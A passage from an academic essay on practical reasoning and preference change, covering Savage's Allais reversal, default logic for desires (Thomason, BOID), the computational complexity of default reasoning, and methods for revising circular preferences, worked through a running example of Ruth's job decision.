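Savage reached his newer preference by reasoning, but that can't explain why he kept it and lost the older one. A conclusion is no more secure than its premises, and one of his premises was his preference for the certain $500,000, which came to him as automatically as his initial preference for Gamble 4.

Savage said that he had "corrected an error", while conceding that in one sense preferences are subjective and can't be wrong. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and realises his mistake. But the story could just as well go the other way. A man who refuses to buy a radio for the car he owns might reflect that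 he would have readily added it to the original bill, and conclude that he is being stingy with himself.

Dietrich and colleagues find no mistake behind Savage's first preference. Allais had stated every prize and every probability, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them. He didn't act against his better judgement, and his preference didn't come from bad reasoning, since he hadn't reasoned about it at all. They conclude that he kept the preference for Gamble 3 because he approved of the table as a way of looking at the choice. His theory describes options by what they yield in each possible state of the world, as the table does, so he naturally trusted preferences he formed while looking at it. But he didn't reach this approval by reasoning either, and he still felt an "intuitive attraction" to Gamble 4.

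A different table shows how much depends on this. Suppose Gamble 3 still pays $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11, but Gamble 4 pays its $2,500,000 on tickets 91 to 100. The chances and prizes are still the ones Allais offered. The two gambles now pay the same only on tickets 12 to 90, when both pay nothing. Of the remaining 21 tickets, eleven pay $500,000 under Gamble 3 and ten pay $2,500,000 under Gamble 4. Many people would prefer Gamble 4 if they knew that one of those 21 tickets would be drawn. By the rule Savage used at stage 3, they would conclude that they prefer Gamble 4 overall, which was his answer at lunch.

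Someone who prefers Gamble 3 with the first table and Gamble 4 with the second hasn't broken the sure-thing principle, but they have to deny either that preferences must be transitive or that only the probabilities of the prizes matter (the reduction principle). *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests recasting the dispute between Allais and Savage as one about these two assumptions. Savage's theory includes both, so he can't allow the choice of table to change which gamble someone prefers. But a person who doesn't already accept the theory may well find that the table does change their preference.

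Thoma's work suggests a way to criticise a description without assuming Savage's theory. Thoma argues that rationality governs how people describe their choices as well as how they choose. If I have beliefs about the weather and think it matters, but decide whether to take an umbrella without considering whether it will rain, my choice is irrational even if my preferences are coherent. A description should include the features the agent judges important, as far as this is worth the effort.

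This helps with Ruth and the firm's brochure. By her own standards she was thinking better at lunch with her parents, since the brochure made her forget something she considers important. It doesn't help much with the gambles. Allais's description already included the prizes and the probabilities, which are all that matters in Savage's theory. The table adds only which tickets win in both gambles, and his theory implies that he shouldn't care about that.

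His change of mind therefore gives little support to economists who hope to find people's true preferences by removing their mistakes. It also doesn't show that others would follow him, and experimenters have since tried his argument on people who knew no decision theory. Many theorists think a theory of how people ought to choose is unaffected if people often break its axioms. Shafer (1986) disagrees in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that Savage's case for his axioms relies heavily on assumptions that empirical research has refuted. The four stages do assume that people trust the table more than their first reaction, which need not be true.

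### What relinquishing a preference involves

In Brandom's fifth step, Ruth may give up her preference for the new job. In the model of Dietrich and colleagues, her reasoning can give her a preference for her present job and the belief that it conflicts with her preference for the new one. But reasoning can't remove the earlier preference, so something else has to end the conflict.

Reasoning may still help indirectly. Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways:

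- It can remove the grounds for an attitude, which may then disappear automatically. Ruth may stop wanting the job once she works out that she wouldn't be near her parents.
- Some attitudes expire if nothing renews them, and a new attitude that conflicts with them can prevent the renewal. If Ruth now thinks of herself as someone who is staying, each day gives her less occasion to want the new job.
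- An attitude that someone has formed deliberately can crowd out one that they had without being aware of it.

Savage's lingering attraction to Gamble 4 suggests that none of these is certain to work.

Drucker (2021), in *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)*, thinks that Broome draws the limits of reasoning too narrowly. He imagines someone who finds bear tracks in a shop after a break-in and concludes that the bear came from the local zoo, which has the only bear for miles. Then they remember that the circus has one too, and say that the bear therefore needn't have come from the zoo. In Drucker's view, this is the conclusion of an argument, and it expresses the loss of a belief. Reasoning can also remove a feeling. The speaker is tempted to be angry with the bear's keeper, reflects that the keeper is a good person and that it must have been an accident, and concludes, "So I don't hate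 them at all". By the same pattern, Ruth could think, "The job would take me away from my parents. So I wouldn't rather have it after all."

Drucker also argues more generally that if only automatic processes can remove one of two contradictory beliefs, it is strange that rationality should require anyone to remove it, because nobody can have a duty to carry out an automatic process, such as digestion, in a particular way.

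A defender of Broome could reply that the speaker acquired the new belief that the bear may have come from the circus, and that the old belief then vanished by itself. The two descriptions are hard to choose between here because the old belief disappears as soon as the new one forms. Preferences can take longer to disappear. Ruth may sincerely conclude that she wouldn't rather have the job and an hour later catch herself looking at flats by the sea. Broome's view explains this easily, since it treats drawing the conclusion and losing the preference as separate events. Drucker could answer that the preference disappeared and then came back, and nothing in Ruth's behaviour rules that out. His argument about duties is stronger, but it may show only that people have a duty to do what they can to get rid of a contradiction, such as looking at both sides of it together, as Savage did.

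Brandom offers another way for reasoning to remove a preference, because he regards a stated preference as a commitment. People can withdraw a commitment by saying so, and they can do it for a reason. Ruth can tell the firm, her friends and herself that she no longer prefers the new job, and from then on nobody may hold her to it. The model doesn't rule this out, since withdrawing a commitment is an act and the rules cover only how attitudes are formed. But she withdraws her attitudinal preference, the one she expresses in words. If she is still disposed to sign the contract when it arrives, she is like the smoker who prefers health but lights a cigarette.

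## Can a program turn wishes into workable goals?

Computer programs can reason by a rule that applies only when some attitude is absent, though on Broome's account people can't. In 1980 Raymond Reiter introduced default logic, whose rules, called defaults, lead to a conclusion unless it conflicts with something else the reasoner accepts. Suppose you asked your daughter to turn off the porch light. One default leads you to conclude that it is off. But it was on when you last saw it, and another default leads you to conclude that it is still on. You have a reason for each conclusion but can accept only one.

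The philosopher Richmond Thomason gives this example in *Desires and Defaults* (2010), a working version of a conference paper from 2000, and argues that desires behave in a similar way. He was dissatisfied with planning programs, which receive a goal and search for a series of actions that will achieve it. People often decide that a goal isn't worth having, but such a program never does. Someone planning a long-awaited holiday may find that the travel would cost too much and take too long, and settle for visiting fewer places.

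Thomason calls immediate desires "wishes" and calls those that survive as practical goals "wants." Wishes in this sense are much like raw preferences, although a wish need not compare two outcomes.

### Defaults for beliefs and desires

In Thomason's first system, called BD, a programmer describes an agent with three lists:

- facts, which the agent does not give up while reasoning
- belief defaults, such as "if it rains, I'll get wet"
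- desire defaults, such as "if coffee is available, I'd like decaf"

A default can also have no condition, as in "I'd like a long holiday". From these lists, one can work out the agent's extensions. An extension is a stable set of conclusions, which Thomason reads as what the agent believes and wants, all things considered. One way to find an extension is to guess it and then test the guess:

1. Start with the facts and whatever follows from them.
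2. Look for a default whose condition is among the conclusions so far and whose conclusion doesn't contradict the guess. Skip a desire default if belief defaults whose conditions are already met lead to the opposite conclusion.
3. Add the default's conclusion, along with everything that now follows logically.
4. Repeat until no default adds anything. If the result is exactly the set guessed at the start, it is an extension.

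The guess is needed because a default depends on everything the agent will end up accepting, including conclusions it has not reached yet.

### A holiday, some savings and a wet walk

Suppose I'd like a long holiday, but I would need time off work and can't get it. If the need for time off and the refusal are both facts, they imply that I won't have the holiday. Every extension includes the facts, so my wish never becomes a want.

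Now suppose that I can get the time off but would also like to save more money this year, and I can't do both. If I guess that I'll take the holiday and not save, the wish for the holiday applies and the wish to save doesn't, because it contradicts the guess. The process therefore ends with what I guessed. The guess that I'll save and not take the holiday works equally well, so there are two extensions, and nothing in the logic favours either.

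Ruth's case has the same form. The facts are that the new job means living far away, and that living far away rules out weekly visits. She wishes for both the job and the visits. In one extension she takes the job but doesn't visit every week, and in the other she visits every week but doesn't take the job. A program could therefore find the two options she has to compare, which Ruth needed some deliberation to do.

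In the third case, a walker expects rain, believes that rain will make him wet, and would like to stay dry even if it rains. Suppose he guesses that it will rain and he'll stay dry. Once he concludes that it will rain, the belief default leads to his getting wet, so he must skip the desire default. He can't apply the belief default either, because it contradicts his guess. He is left with only the conclusion that it will rain, which is not all he guessed, so the guess fails. The guess that it will rain and he'll get wet succeeds, and it is the only extension.

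Thomason gives beliefs priority over desires to prevent wishful thinking. Without this rule, someone who had left an umbrella at home and wanted it within the hour could plan just to wait for it. The rule applies even though a belief may be mistaken.

However, the walker has only learned that he can't satisfy his preference for being dry, and he has found no fault with the preference itself. A want in Thomason's sense has to be achievable, whereas people can have considered preferences about things beyond their control, such as hurricanes. So these wants are a narrower class than considered preferences.

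### Coffee that must be available

Giving priority to beliefs stops a desire from overriding a belief, but it doesn't help when the agent has no belief to override. Thomason imagines someone who would like decaf coffee and believes they can have it only if it is available, but has no belief about whether it is. Nothing blocks the desire default, so the agent concludes that they will have decaf, and then that decaf must be available.

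Thomason regards this conclusion as harmless if the extension describes only the best outcome that the agent's beliefs allow. But such a description is of little use to an agent that has to act. His fuller system, BDP, adds plans, which are lists of actions. The program combines a plan with an extension of the earlier kind, then sets the desire defaults aside and checks whether everything in the combination follows from the facts, the belief defaults and the plan. It rejects the combination if anything is included only because the agent wishes for it.

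In the coffee example, the agent can order decaf, which works only if decaf is available. Suppose the agent assumes that the café has coffee, and that a café with coffee has decaf. Together with the plan to order, those beliefs imply that the agent will have decaf, so the plan passes the test. If the agent has no beliefs about what the café serves, the plan fails the test, because only the wish implies that decaf is available or that the agent will have it.

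The check is too strict in one respect. An extension includes every wish that nothing contradicts, and the check requires all of them to follow from the agent's beliefs and plan. Suppose Ruth would like sunshine on the day she moves, and has no belief about the weather. No plan of hers can make sunshine follow, so the program will reject all her plans, including those for getting the job. Thomason notes that more desires mean fewer plans, and describes a case in which an agent that knows too little has no plan left. A usable program would have to set the wish for sunshine aside and plan for the rest.

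The check can also be too lenient. Thomason describes a world of toy blocks in which an agent can move block A only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose the agent wishes that block B were not on top of A right now. If the agent plans to move A, and the plan is sure to be carried out, it follows that B isn't on top of A. The program would accept moving A as a way of fulfilling the wish, as if planning to post a letter could ensure that it had already been written. Causal decision theorists have a similar complaint about Jeffrey's formula. Thomason suspects that the solution is to represent causes explicitly.

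### How one wish leads to another

A programmer has to write down each desire of Thomason's agents. In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason try to derive some desires from others. They follow the philosopher John Horty, who represents reasons as prioritised defaults, which are defaults ranked by strength, though some pairs may be left unranked.

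In their example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds they have forgotten their toothpaste. Later, on the way to an appointment, they pass a drugstore and decide to buy some. Wassel and Thomason add a rule for producing new defaults: if an agent desires to do something that requires a resource, the agent also desires to have that resource, with the same priority. The traveller has a standing desire to brush their teeth at bedtime, so they also desire to have toothpaste.

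At first, the traveller can't make a complete plan, because they don't know where to buy toothpaste and have no time to find out. The gap in the plan creates a further desire to know where a drugstore is. Seeing one satisfies that desire and lets the traveller return to the plan. The new desire depends on the original one. If the traveller stopped caring about clean teeth, they would lose interest in drugstores, and anything that mattered more than brushing would also matter more than finding a drugstore.

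This works well for means, but it doesn't produce final ends. Wassel and Thomason acknowledge that decisions such as choosing a career or a partner may not arise from a motive and an opportunity in this way, so their method would be little help to Kate.

They also admit that it can't produce a compromise. Suppose a dieter wants a slice of cheesecake and wants just as much to keep to the diet. There are two extensions, one in which the dieter eats the cheesecake and one in which the dieter keeps to the diet. A sensible person might order a low-calorie dessert, which would partly satisfy the craving and do the diet little harm. But no default has the low-calorie dessert as its conclusion, so it appears in neither extension.

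One could add a wish for something sweet, but then the programmer would have found the compromise, not the program. Ruth found her own compromise when she reconsidered what closeness to her parents involved and came up with phone calls and a month together in August. A program that can only fulfill or drop the wish to "visit every week" won't produce a plan like the month in August.

### Desires with other things equal

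Thomason's defaults don't rank outcomes, let alone measure how much better one is than another. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, define desires in terms of a ranking of possible situations. They show that desiring the job can't simply mean that Ruth ranks every situation in which she has it at least as high as every situation in which she doesn't, because this definition fails when she has more than one desire. If she also desired weekly visits in this sense, she would have to rank the new job with monthly visits at least as high as her present job with weekly ones, and also the reverse, so she would have to be indifferent between them.

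They propose instead that an agent desires something if the agent prefers having it to not having it, other things being equal. This definition fits Ruth better because it leaves open how she ranks the new job with monthly visits against her present job with weekly ones. Doyle and colleagues prove that desires defined this way generally leave such comparisons open.

An agent's desires can depend on what it believes is possible. Suppose I prefer to wear a raincoat if I'm standing in the rain and not to wear one if I'm dry. Then I desire neither to wear the coat nor to leave it off, because my preference depends on the weather. If I learn that I'll be standing in the rain, I will desire to wear the coat, though my ranking of the possibilities hasn't changed. Bradley's dinner guest, who chose his wine according to what his hosts were serving, was in the same position.

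The logic also exposes a mistake that planning programs can make. Many of them break a goal with two parts into two separate goals. Imagine that Ruth ranks the following outcomes, best first:

1. She signs the new contract and gives notice at her present job.
2. She does neither.
3. She gives notice without signing the contract.
4. She signs the contract without giving notice.

A person with a job offer may want to sign the new contract and give notice at her current job, but want neither action without the other. A program that split this into two separate goals might have her give notice even after the new firm had withdrawn its offer.

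### Agents that put duty or desire first

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) extends Thomason's approach to cover promises and other obligations. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the program keeps a separate set of default rules for each. Intentions here are decisions the agent has already made.

Broersen and colleagues resolve many conflicts by ranking an agent's sets of beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Six of the 24 possible rankings put beliefs first and so avoid wishful thinking. They call an agent social if its obligations outrank its desires and selfish if the reverse is true. If intentions outrank both, the agent is "simple-minded" or stable.

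The program starts with what the agent has observed and applies belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the next set in the ranking, returns to the belief rules to derive the consequences, and continues until nothing changes. For example, an agent intends to go to a conference and would like a good hotel, but it has an obligation not to spend too much, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A social agent applies the obligation before the desire and concludes that it will stay in a cheap hotel, while a selfish agent chooses the good one.

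Brandom thinks obligations need not depend on a desire to fulfil them, and in BOID they don't. Ruth's promise to her colleagues would count against taking the new job even if she didn't care about keeping the promise. If she were a selfish agent, though, her desire for the job would still outrank it. But ranking all obligations above all desires, or the reverse, is crude. Brandom's bank employee might reasonably leave off the necktie to get fired, but a social agent would wear it because it always puts obligations first.

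The paper also describes a working prototype, written in the programming language Prolog, and its results on Thomason's impossible holiday. When beliefs took priority over desires, the agent concluded that it would get no time off and so no holiday. When desires took priority, it expected to go on holiday without getting time off.

Applying belief rules first also closes a gap in Thomason's definition, which checks for conflict only one belief ahead. Suppose the walker's wish to stay dry doesn't depend on rain, and he considers it before concluding that it will rain. No single belief default yet lets him conclude that he will get wet, so he may apply the wish, which then blocks the belief that the rain will make him wet. A BOID agent that applies belief rules first would already have concluded that it will get wet.

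Another problem is that defaults work in only one direction. For the holiday example, Broersen and colleagues wrote the rule "if there is no time off, there is no holiday". Suppose they had written "if there is a holiday, there is time off". The agent would conclude that it had no time off, find nothing against the holiday, and add it. The belief rule would then be blocked because it contradicts the earlier conclusion, and the agent would again end up with a holiday and no time off.

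In a later paper, *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) accept results of this form as realistic because the wish hasn't displaced a belief. That is a serious drawback in a model of consideration, though it may be a reasonable definition of realism, because the rule fails when agents reason from a preferred outcome to what it would bring, as Brandom's do. Ruth avoided the problem above only because her beliefs about the distance counted as facts, which can't have exceptions.

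*BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) adds rules that lead from a purpose back to what it requires, such as "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available". An agent that doesn't know whether the café has decaf then forms only a conditional intention, to have decaf if there is any. If the agent is sure there is none, it intends not to have decaf and drops any earlier intention that depended on having it. The new rules don't change the agent's desires, so it still wishes for decaf.

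BOID agents also work out complete extensions before choosing one, because a decision can create new obligations. In an example that Broersen and colleagues borrow, Al has promised a task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris. If Al decides to let Bob down, he must tell him. The task for Bob may be trivial, but telling him nothing would make Al look unreliable. This duty arises only after Al decides, but he should consider it while deciding.

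### The cost of checking

Before a program can apply a default, it must check that nothing else the agent accepts rules out the conclusion, and this may take a very long time.

In 1992, Georg Gottlob studied default logic for simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". He proved that deciding whether an extension exists and deciding whether some extension contains a given conclusion are both Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while deciding whether every extension contains it is Π₂ᵖ-complete. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) summarises these results.

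These classes lie above NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. With defaults, even checking can be as hard as any problem in NP. To confirm a proposed extension in which Ruth takes the job, for example, a program has to establish that various statements don't contradict one another. A program that could answer Gottlob's questions quickly in every case could also solve every NP problem quickly. Thomason uses a richer logic that can also express statements about all or some objects, and no program can decide in every case whether a set of statements in this logic is consistent.

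These results concern the worst cases, and a computer could find Ruth's two extensions immediately. Restricting the language also helps. Beyersdorff and colleagues classify every possible choice of logical connectives by how hard it is to decide whether an extension exists, and the difficulty ranges from Gottlob's level down to trivial. But *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) describes this as a trade-off, since a simpler language can express less.

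*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) uses a different logic, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Its agents start with lists of acceptable outcomes, best first. On Saturdays Alice would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. If she learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. If John is at home but the law forbids him visitors, she still desires to see him, but if she is law-abiding, she again goes to her parents.

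This is a practical way to turn wishes into goals, but the lists already contain most of the deliberation, so Alice doesn't work out that her parents are second best. If two of her lists conflict and she hasn't said which matters more, neither gives her a preferred outcome.

### How many of Brandom's steps do they carry out?

These systems are good at working out the consequences of an outcome if the rules run in the right direction, but they do much less to find the beliefs this requires. Ruth had to notice that she was relying on a belief about the weekend drive, whereas in one of these systems a programmer would have typed it in. Thomason concedes that a realistic agent would have far too many wishes to enter by hand, and that he has no good ideas about how to implement his system.

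In the next step, Ruth judges the consequences by her other preferences. The systems do only part of this. They can detect that monthly visits are incompatible with weekly ones, but they can't determine how much this matters to her unless a programmer has supplied a ranking of her wishes.

They also don't give up anything in the last step. When a belief or a stronger desire blocks a default, the default stays on the list and will apply again if the obstacle disappears. This fits Ruth, who would still take the job if the firm moved it to her parents' town, but not someone who sees that a preference was foolish and stops having it. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2011), a survey, Thomason writes that he is "not altogether happy with that theory". In a 2016 handbook chapter with the same main title, he concludes that nobody yet has an adequate logic of practical reasoning, though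 the materials for one exist.

Choosing between extensions also requires a separate method. If two extensions contain different beliefs about the world, an agent shouldn't choose the more pleasant one, because that would bring back wishful thinking. Thomason advises settling on the most plausible beliefs first, then choosing the best plan that fits them. To compare plans, he suggests calculating utilities, which works best for decisions that come up repeatedly and have natural scales, such as cost. Broersen and colleagues list other methods, including choosing at random, taking the largest extension and taking the one that overlaps most with the others. They say all of these have drawbacks and leave the question to further research.

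Ruth's choice became easy once she valued her present job at 50 and the new job far from her parents at 20. None of these programs could have supplied those numbers. Without them, or some principle for deciding which preference should take priority, her two extensions are equally reasonable.

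## Which preference should give way when several conflict?

Suppose Ruth is also considering a year of unpaid leave. Comparing her options two at a time, she prefers the new job (A) to her present job (B), her present job to the leave (C), and the leave to the new job. Her preferences now go in a circle, like the ones about fruit.

She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three. Each repair gives her a different ranking, best first:

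- If she reverses A over B, she gets B, C, A.
- If she reverses B over C, she gets C, A, B.
- If she reverses C over A, she gets A, B, C.

The other three possible rankings would each reverse two of her preferences. All six are transitive, so she can't use transitivity to decide which one to adopt, just as default logic provides no way to choose between two extensions. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to choose by ranking the preferences themselves, by changing as little as possible, and by considering how well everything the agent wants fits together.

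### Preferences about preferences

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The latter is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order desires about which desire to act on. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving, in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain, not on the craving.

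In "Preference among Preferences" (1974), Jeffrey considered people who prefer one thing but would rather prefer another. In his decision theory every proposition has a desirability, including propositions about what the agent prefers. A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer being someone who prefers abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first compares smoking with abstaining and the second compares two states of the smoker's mind.

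Amartya Sen, in "Rational Fools" (1977), ranked whole orderings. He objected that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare and choices. Someone might choose by one ordering but think it would be morally better to choose by another. Ruth could rank her three repairs in the same way. If she most wants to be someone who puts rest after work, she can place the ranking A, B, C above the other two and give up her preference for the leave over the new job.

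It isn't clear what it means to prefer a preference. *Preference over preferences* offers a formal model in which it means preferring to behave as if one had the preference. On this reading, someone who would rather prefer x to y values the act of willingly giving up y for x. On Jeffrey's reading, they want to have the preference itself, possibly for reasons unrelated to x and y, as when MacIntosh's prisoners benefit from having new preferences.

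Another argument is that Jeffrey's smoker can't be rational. Preferring to abstain would presumably lead the smoker to abstain, which the smoker thinks is worse. If preferences matter only because of the choices they lead to, rational agents should always prefer the preferences they already have. Second-order preferences can then be grounds for criticising first-order ones only if people also care about something else, such as what kind of person they are. I think people plainly do, but this means a second-order preference is not simply a better-informed opinion about the options.

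The philosopher Gary Watson made a more general objection in 1975. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Ruth may wish she cared less about rest, but she could instead give up that wish and keep her preference for the leave. Her higher-order ranking of her preferences could even be circular. She might think A over B matters more than B over C, B over C more than C over A, and C over A more than A over B. She would again have three ways to repair the cycle, and would need to rank these judgements to choose among them.

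Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question remains at any higher level. This describes how the regress stops but gives no reason to stop at one desire rather than another. Ruth may not need such a reason if she has no doubts about her higher ranking. She also had to start with some unexamined standards when she tested the job against her weekly visits.

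So this approach requires Ruth to know in advance which of her preferences matter more. Even then, the result can depend on the order in which she examines her conflicts. Suppose she is also considering retraining as a teacher (D), and has these five preferences, most important first:

1. A over B
2. B over C
3. A over D
4. C over A
5. D over C

Ruth's preferences contain two circles. One runs through A, B and C, the other through A, D and C, and both include C over A. If Ruth starts with the circle through B and drops its least important preference, she gives up C over A, which breaks both circles. If she starts with the circle through D, she gives up D over C. The other circle remains, so she has to give up C over A as well, and she has given up D over C unnecessarily.

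She can avoid this by going through her preferences in order of importance, accepting each one unless it would complete a circle with those she has already accepted. She then skips only her preference for C over A, whichever circle she noticed first.

### Changing as little as possible

Ruth may have no ranking of her preferences, but still think that she should keep as many of them as she can. Logicians have studied this idea mainly for beliefs. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed a theory, now known as AGM after their initials, of how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. In plain words, it requires the following:

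- The agent accepts the new belief, and everything that follows from the revised set.
- The revised beliefs are consistent, unless the new belief contradicts itself.
- The agent adds nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs together with the new one.
- If the new belief is compatible with the old ones, the agent keeps all of them.
- It makes no difference how someone words the new belief.
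- If the agent revises by one belief and a second is compatible with the result, revising by both together has the same effect as adding the second afterwards.

These postulates don't determine which old belief to give up. Gärdenfors showed that an agent who obeys them behaves as if some beliefs were more "entrenched" than others, and gives up the less entrenched ones first.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted this approach to preferences. He distinguishes four changes: an agent can acquire a preference, lose one, start considering a new option or stop considering an old one. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates the first with someone who prefers Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones, and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the food again, they come to prefer Chinese to Afghan. In Hansson's theory, the revised preferences must include the new one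 and otherwise be as similar as possible to the old ones. The agent can also mark some preferences as the last to change. The preferred revision is then the one that changes the marked preferences least, and changes to the other preferences matter only if there is a tie.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revising them takes effort, especially when they involve strong appetites. Old preferences may also reflect reasoning the person has since forgotten. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and remain recognisably themselves. These are good reasons for Ruth not to reverse two preferences when reversing one would do, but each of her three repairs reverses only one.

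Even when one preference is new and has to stay, counting changes doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Ruth used to rank her options A, B, C, and has just come to prefer C to A. One can measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they put in opposite order:

- C, A, B reverses two pairs of the old ranking.
- B, C, A also reverses two.
- C, B, A reverses all three.

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, use this measure and find the same tie. Ruth can't resolve it by keeping only what the two best rankings have in common, because those rankings agree only that C is better than A, which also allows C, B, A, a ranking the count excluded. Haret and Wallner prove that any distance measure that meets four mild conditions leads to this problem.

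Putting numbers on the options doesn't help much either. Grüne-Yanoff points out that Bradley's theory doesn't determine how to redistribute desirabilities in the restaurant example, and considers choosing the revision that changes the fewest of them. Suppose Ruth valued the new job (A) at 80, her present job (B) at 50 and the leave (C) at 40. To rank the leave above the new job, she could raise the leave to 81, which gives the order C, A, B, or lower the new job to 39, which gives B, C, A. Each revision changes one number, so this rule doesn't settle which to make.

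### What a consistent reviser must already have

In an earlier paper, Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, ask what an agent needs in order to make such choices consistently. Their agent starts with a complete ranking and receives a new preference that it has to accept. The ranking rests on direct comparisons, which are those between neighbours. In A, B, C these are A over B and B over C, while A over C follows by transitivity. Haret and Wallner's main postulates are:

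- The revised preferences contain no circle. They consist of the new preference, some of the old direct comparisons, and whatever follows from these.
- The agent keeps every old comparison that isn't part of a circle with the new preference.
- If the agent revises by one preference and a second fits with the result, revising by both at once gives the same result as adding the second afterwards. (Haret and Wallner divide this condition into two postulates.)

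The last condition requires the agent to be consistent about which preferences it keeps. Suppose an agent with the ranking A, B, C, D learns to prefer D to A, and it keeps its preference for A over B but gives up B over C and C over D. If it had also learned to prefer C to D, it would have had to choose between keeping A over B and keeping B over C, and it should again keep A over B.

Haret and Wallner prove that an agent satisfies these postulates exactly when its revisions follow some ranking of its direct comparisons. The agent begins with the new preference and every undisputed comparison. It then goes through the disputed comparisons from the most important down, adding each one unless it would create a cycle. If two comparisons are equally important, it adds both or neither.

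For the result to hold, Haret and Wallner have to limit the last condition to new preferences that don't interfere with each other. Suppose the agent with the ranking A, B, C, D cares least about C over D. When it learns to prefer D to A, it keeps A over B and B over C, and drops C over D. If it also learns to prefer C to A, it can no longer keep both A over B and B over C, and it drops B over C. C over D can then return, because it no longer completes a circle. So even the comparison the agent cares least about can survive because of what else the agent learns.

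Their method can repair Ruth's circle if her preference for the leave (C) over the new job (A) matters least to her, but she has to treat one of the other preferences as new. For example, she might have begun with the ranking B, C, A and just come to prefer A to B.

1. She starts with A over B. All her old comparisons are part of the circle, so nothing is undisputed.
2. She adds B over C, the more important of her two direct comparisons. It now follows that A is better than C.
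3. She tries to add C over A, but this would complete the circle, so she leaves it out.

Her new ranking is A, B, C: the new job, then her present job, then the leave.

But if C over A had been the new preference, she would have had to keep it even though it matters least. Her ranking of A, B, C would have had to change to either C, A, B or B, C, A. So the outcome depends on which preference she acquired last. Giving priority to the newest belief often makes sense because it tends to rest on the latest evidence, but a preference that Ruth formed this morning while reading a brochure has no such advantage. Haret and Wallner assume that the new preference has authority, for example because it expresses a moral rule or a customer's explicit request. Ruth has yet to decide which of her own preferences deserve that authority.

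She also needs to know in advance how she would rank her direct comparisons under every ranking of options she might come to have, because those comparisons change when her ranking of options does. If some comparisons are equally important, the revised preferences may leave options unranked, and the method can't start again from an incomplete ranking.

Haret and Wallner credit Sen with the idea of resolving conflicts between preferences by ranking them, and say they don't aim to settle which choices are right. Their theorem is valuable partly because it connects ranking with minimal change, which look like rival approaches. Anyone who makes minimal changes consistently, in Haret and Wallner's sense, is already acting on a ranking of preferences, so Ruth can't use the rule of minimal change as a substitute for one.

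### Goals and actions that support one another

A ranking treats each preference separately, but people also ask how well their aims fit together. Millgram and Thagard (1996) argue in *Deliberative coherence* that choosing the right plan often means choosing the more coherent one. They describe a program that evaluates goals and actions together, modelled on Thagard's earlier program for comparing scientific hypotheses.

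*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives a general definition of coherence. The agent divides a set of elements, here goals and actions, into those to accept and those to reject. An action that helps to achieve a goal has a positive link to it, which the agent satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two elements that exclude each other have a negative link, which the agent satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent division satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

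The program looks for this division by giving each element an activation between −1 and 1 and updating all the activations at once, over and over. For an element j, it first adds up the influence of the elements linked to it:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of element i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, which is negative if they exclude each other. The program then changes the activation of j:

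- If netⱼ is positive, new aⱼ = 0.95 × aⱼ + netⱼ × (1 − aⱼ).
- Otherwise, new aⱼ = 0.95 × aⱼ + netⱼ × (aⱼ + 1).

The factor 0.95 makes each activation fade by 5% per round, and the brackets keep it between −1 and 1. When the activations stop changing, the program accepts the elements with activations above zero and rejects the others.

Suppose Ruth has three goals: interesting work, living by the sea and visiting her parents every week. An extra element, whose activation is always 1, has a link of 0.1 to each goal, because she wants each for its own sake. The new job has links of 0.1 to interesting work and living by the sea, and her present job has a link of 0.1 to weekly visits. The two jobs have a link of −0.2 to each other because they are mutually exclusive.

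If everything else starts at 0.01, the net input to weekly visits in the first round is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.101. Its activation rises to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.101 × 0.99, or about 0.11. The first column of figures below shows the activations once the network has settled, and the second shows them if her present job starts at 0.8 instead, as it might if she had long assumed she would stay.

| | Everything starts at 0.01 | Present job starts at 0.8 |
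|---|---|---|
| New job | 0.86 | −0.57 |
| Present job | −0.73 | 0.79 |
| Interesting work | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Living by the sea | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Weekly visits | 0.35 | 0.78 |

In the first case, weekly visits end up with less than half the activation of the other goals, although all three started with the same support. The program chooses the new job because it serves two goals. The links work in both directions, so the rejected present job then lowers the activation of weekly visits, the goal it would have served. If a link of −0.1 is added between the new job and weekly visits, because the distance makes them incompatible, weekly visits settle at −0.59 and the program rejects the goal.

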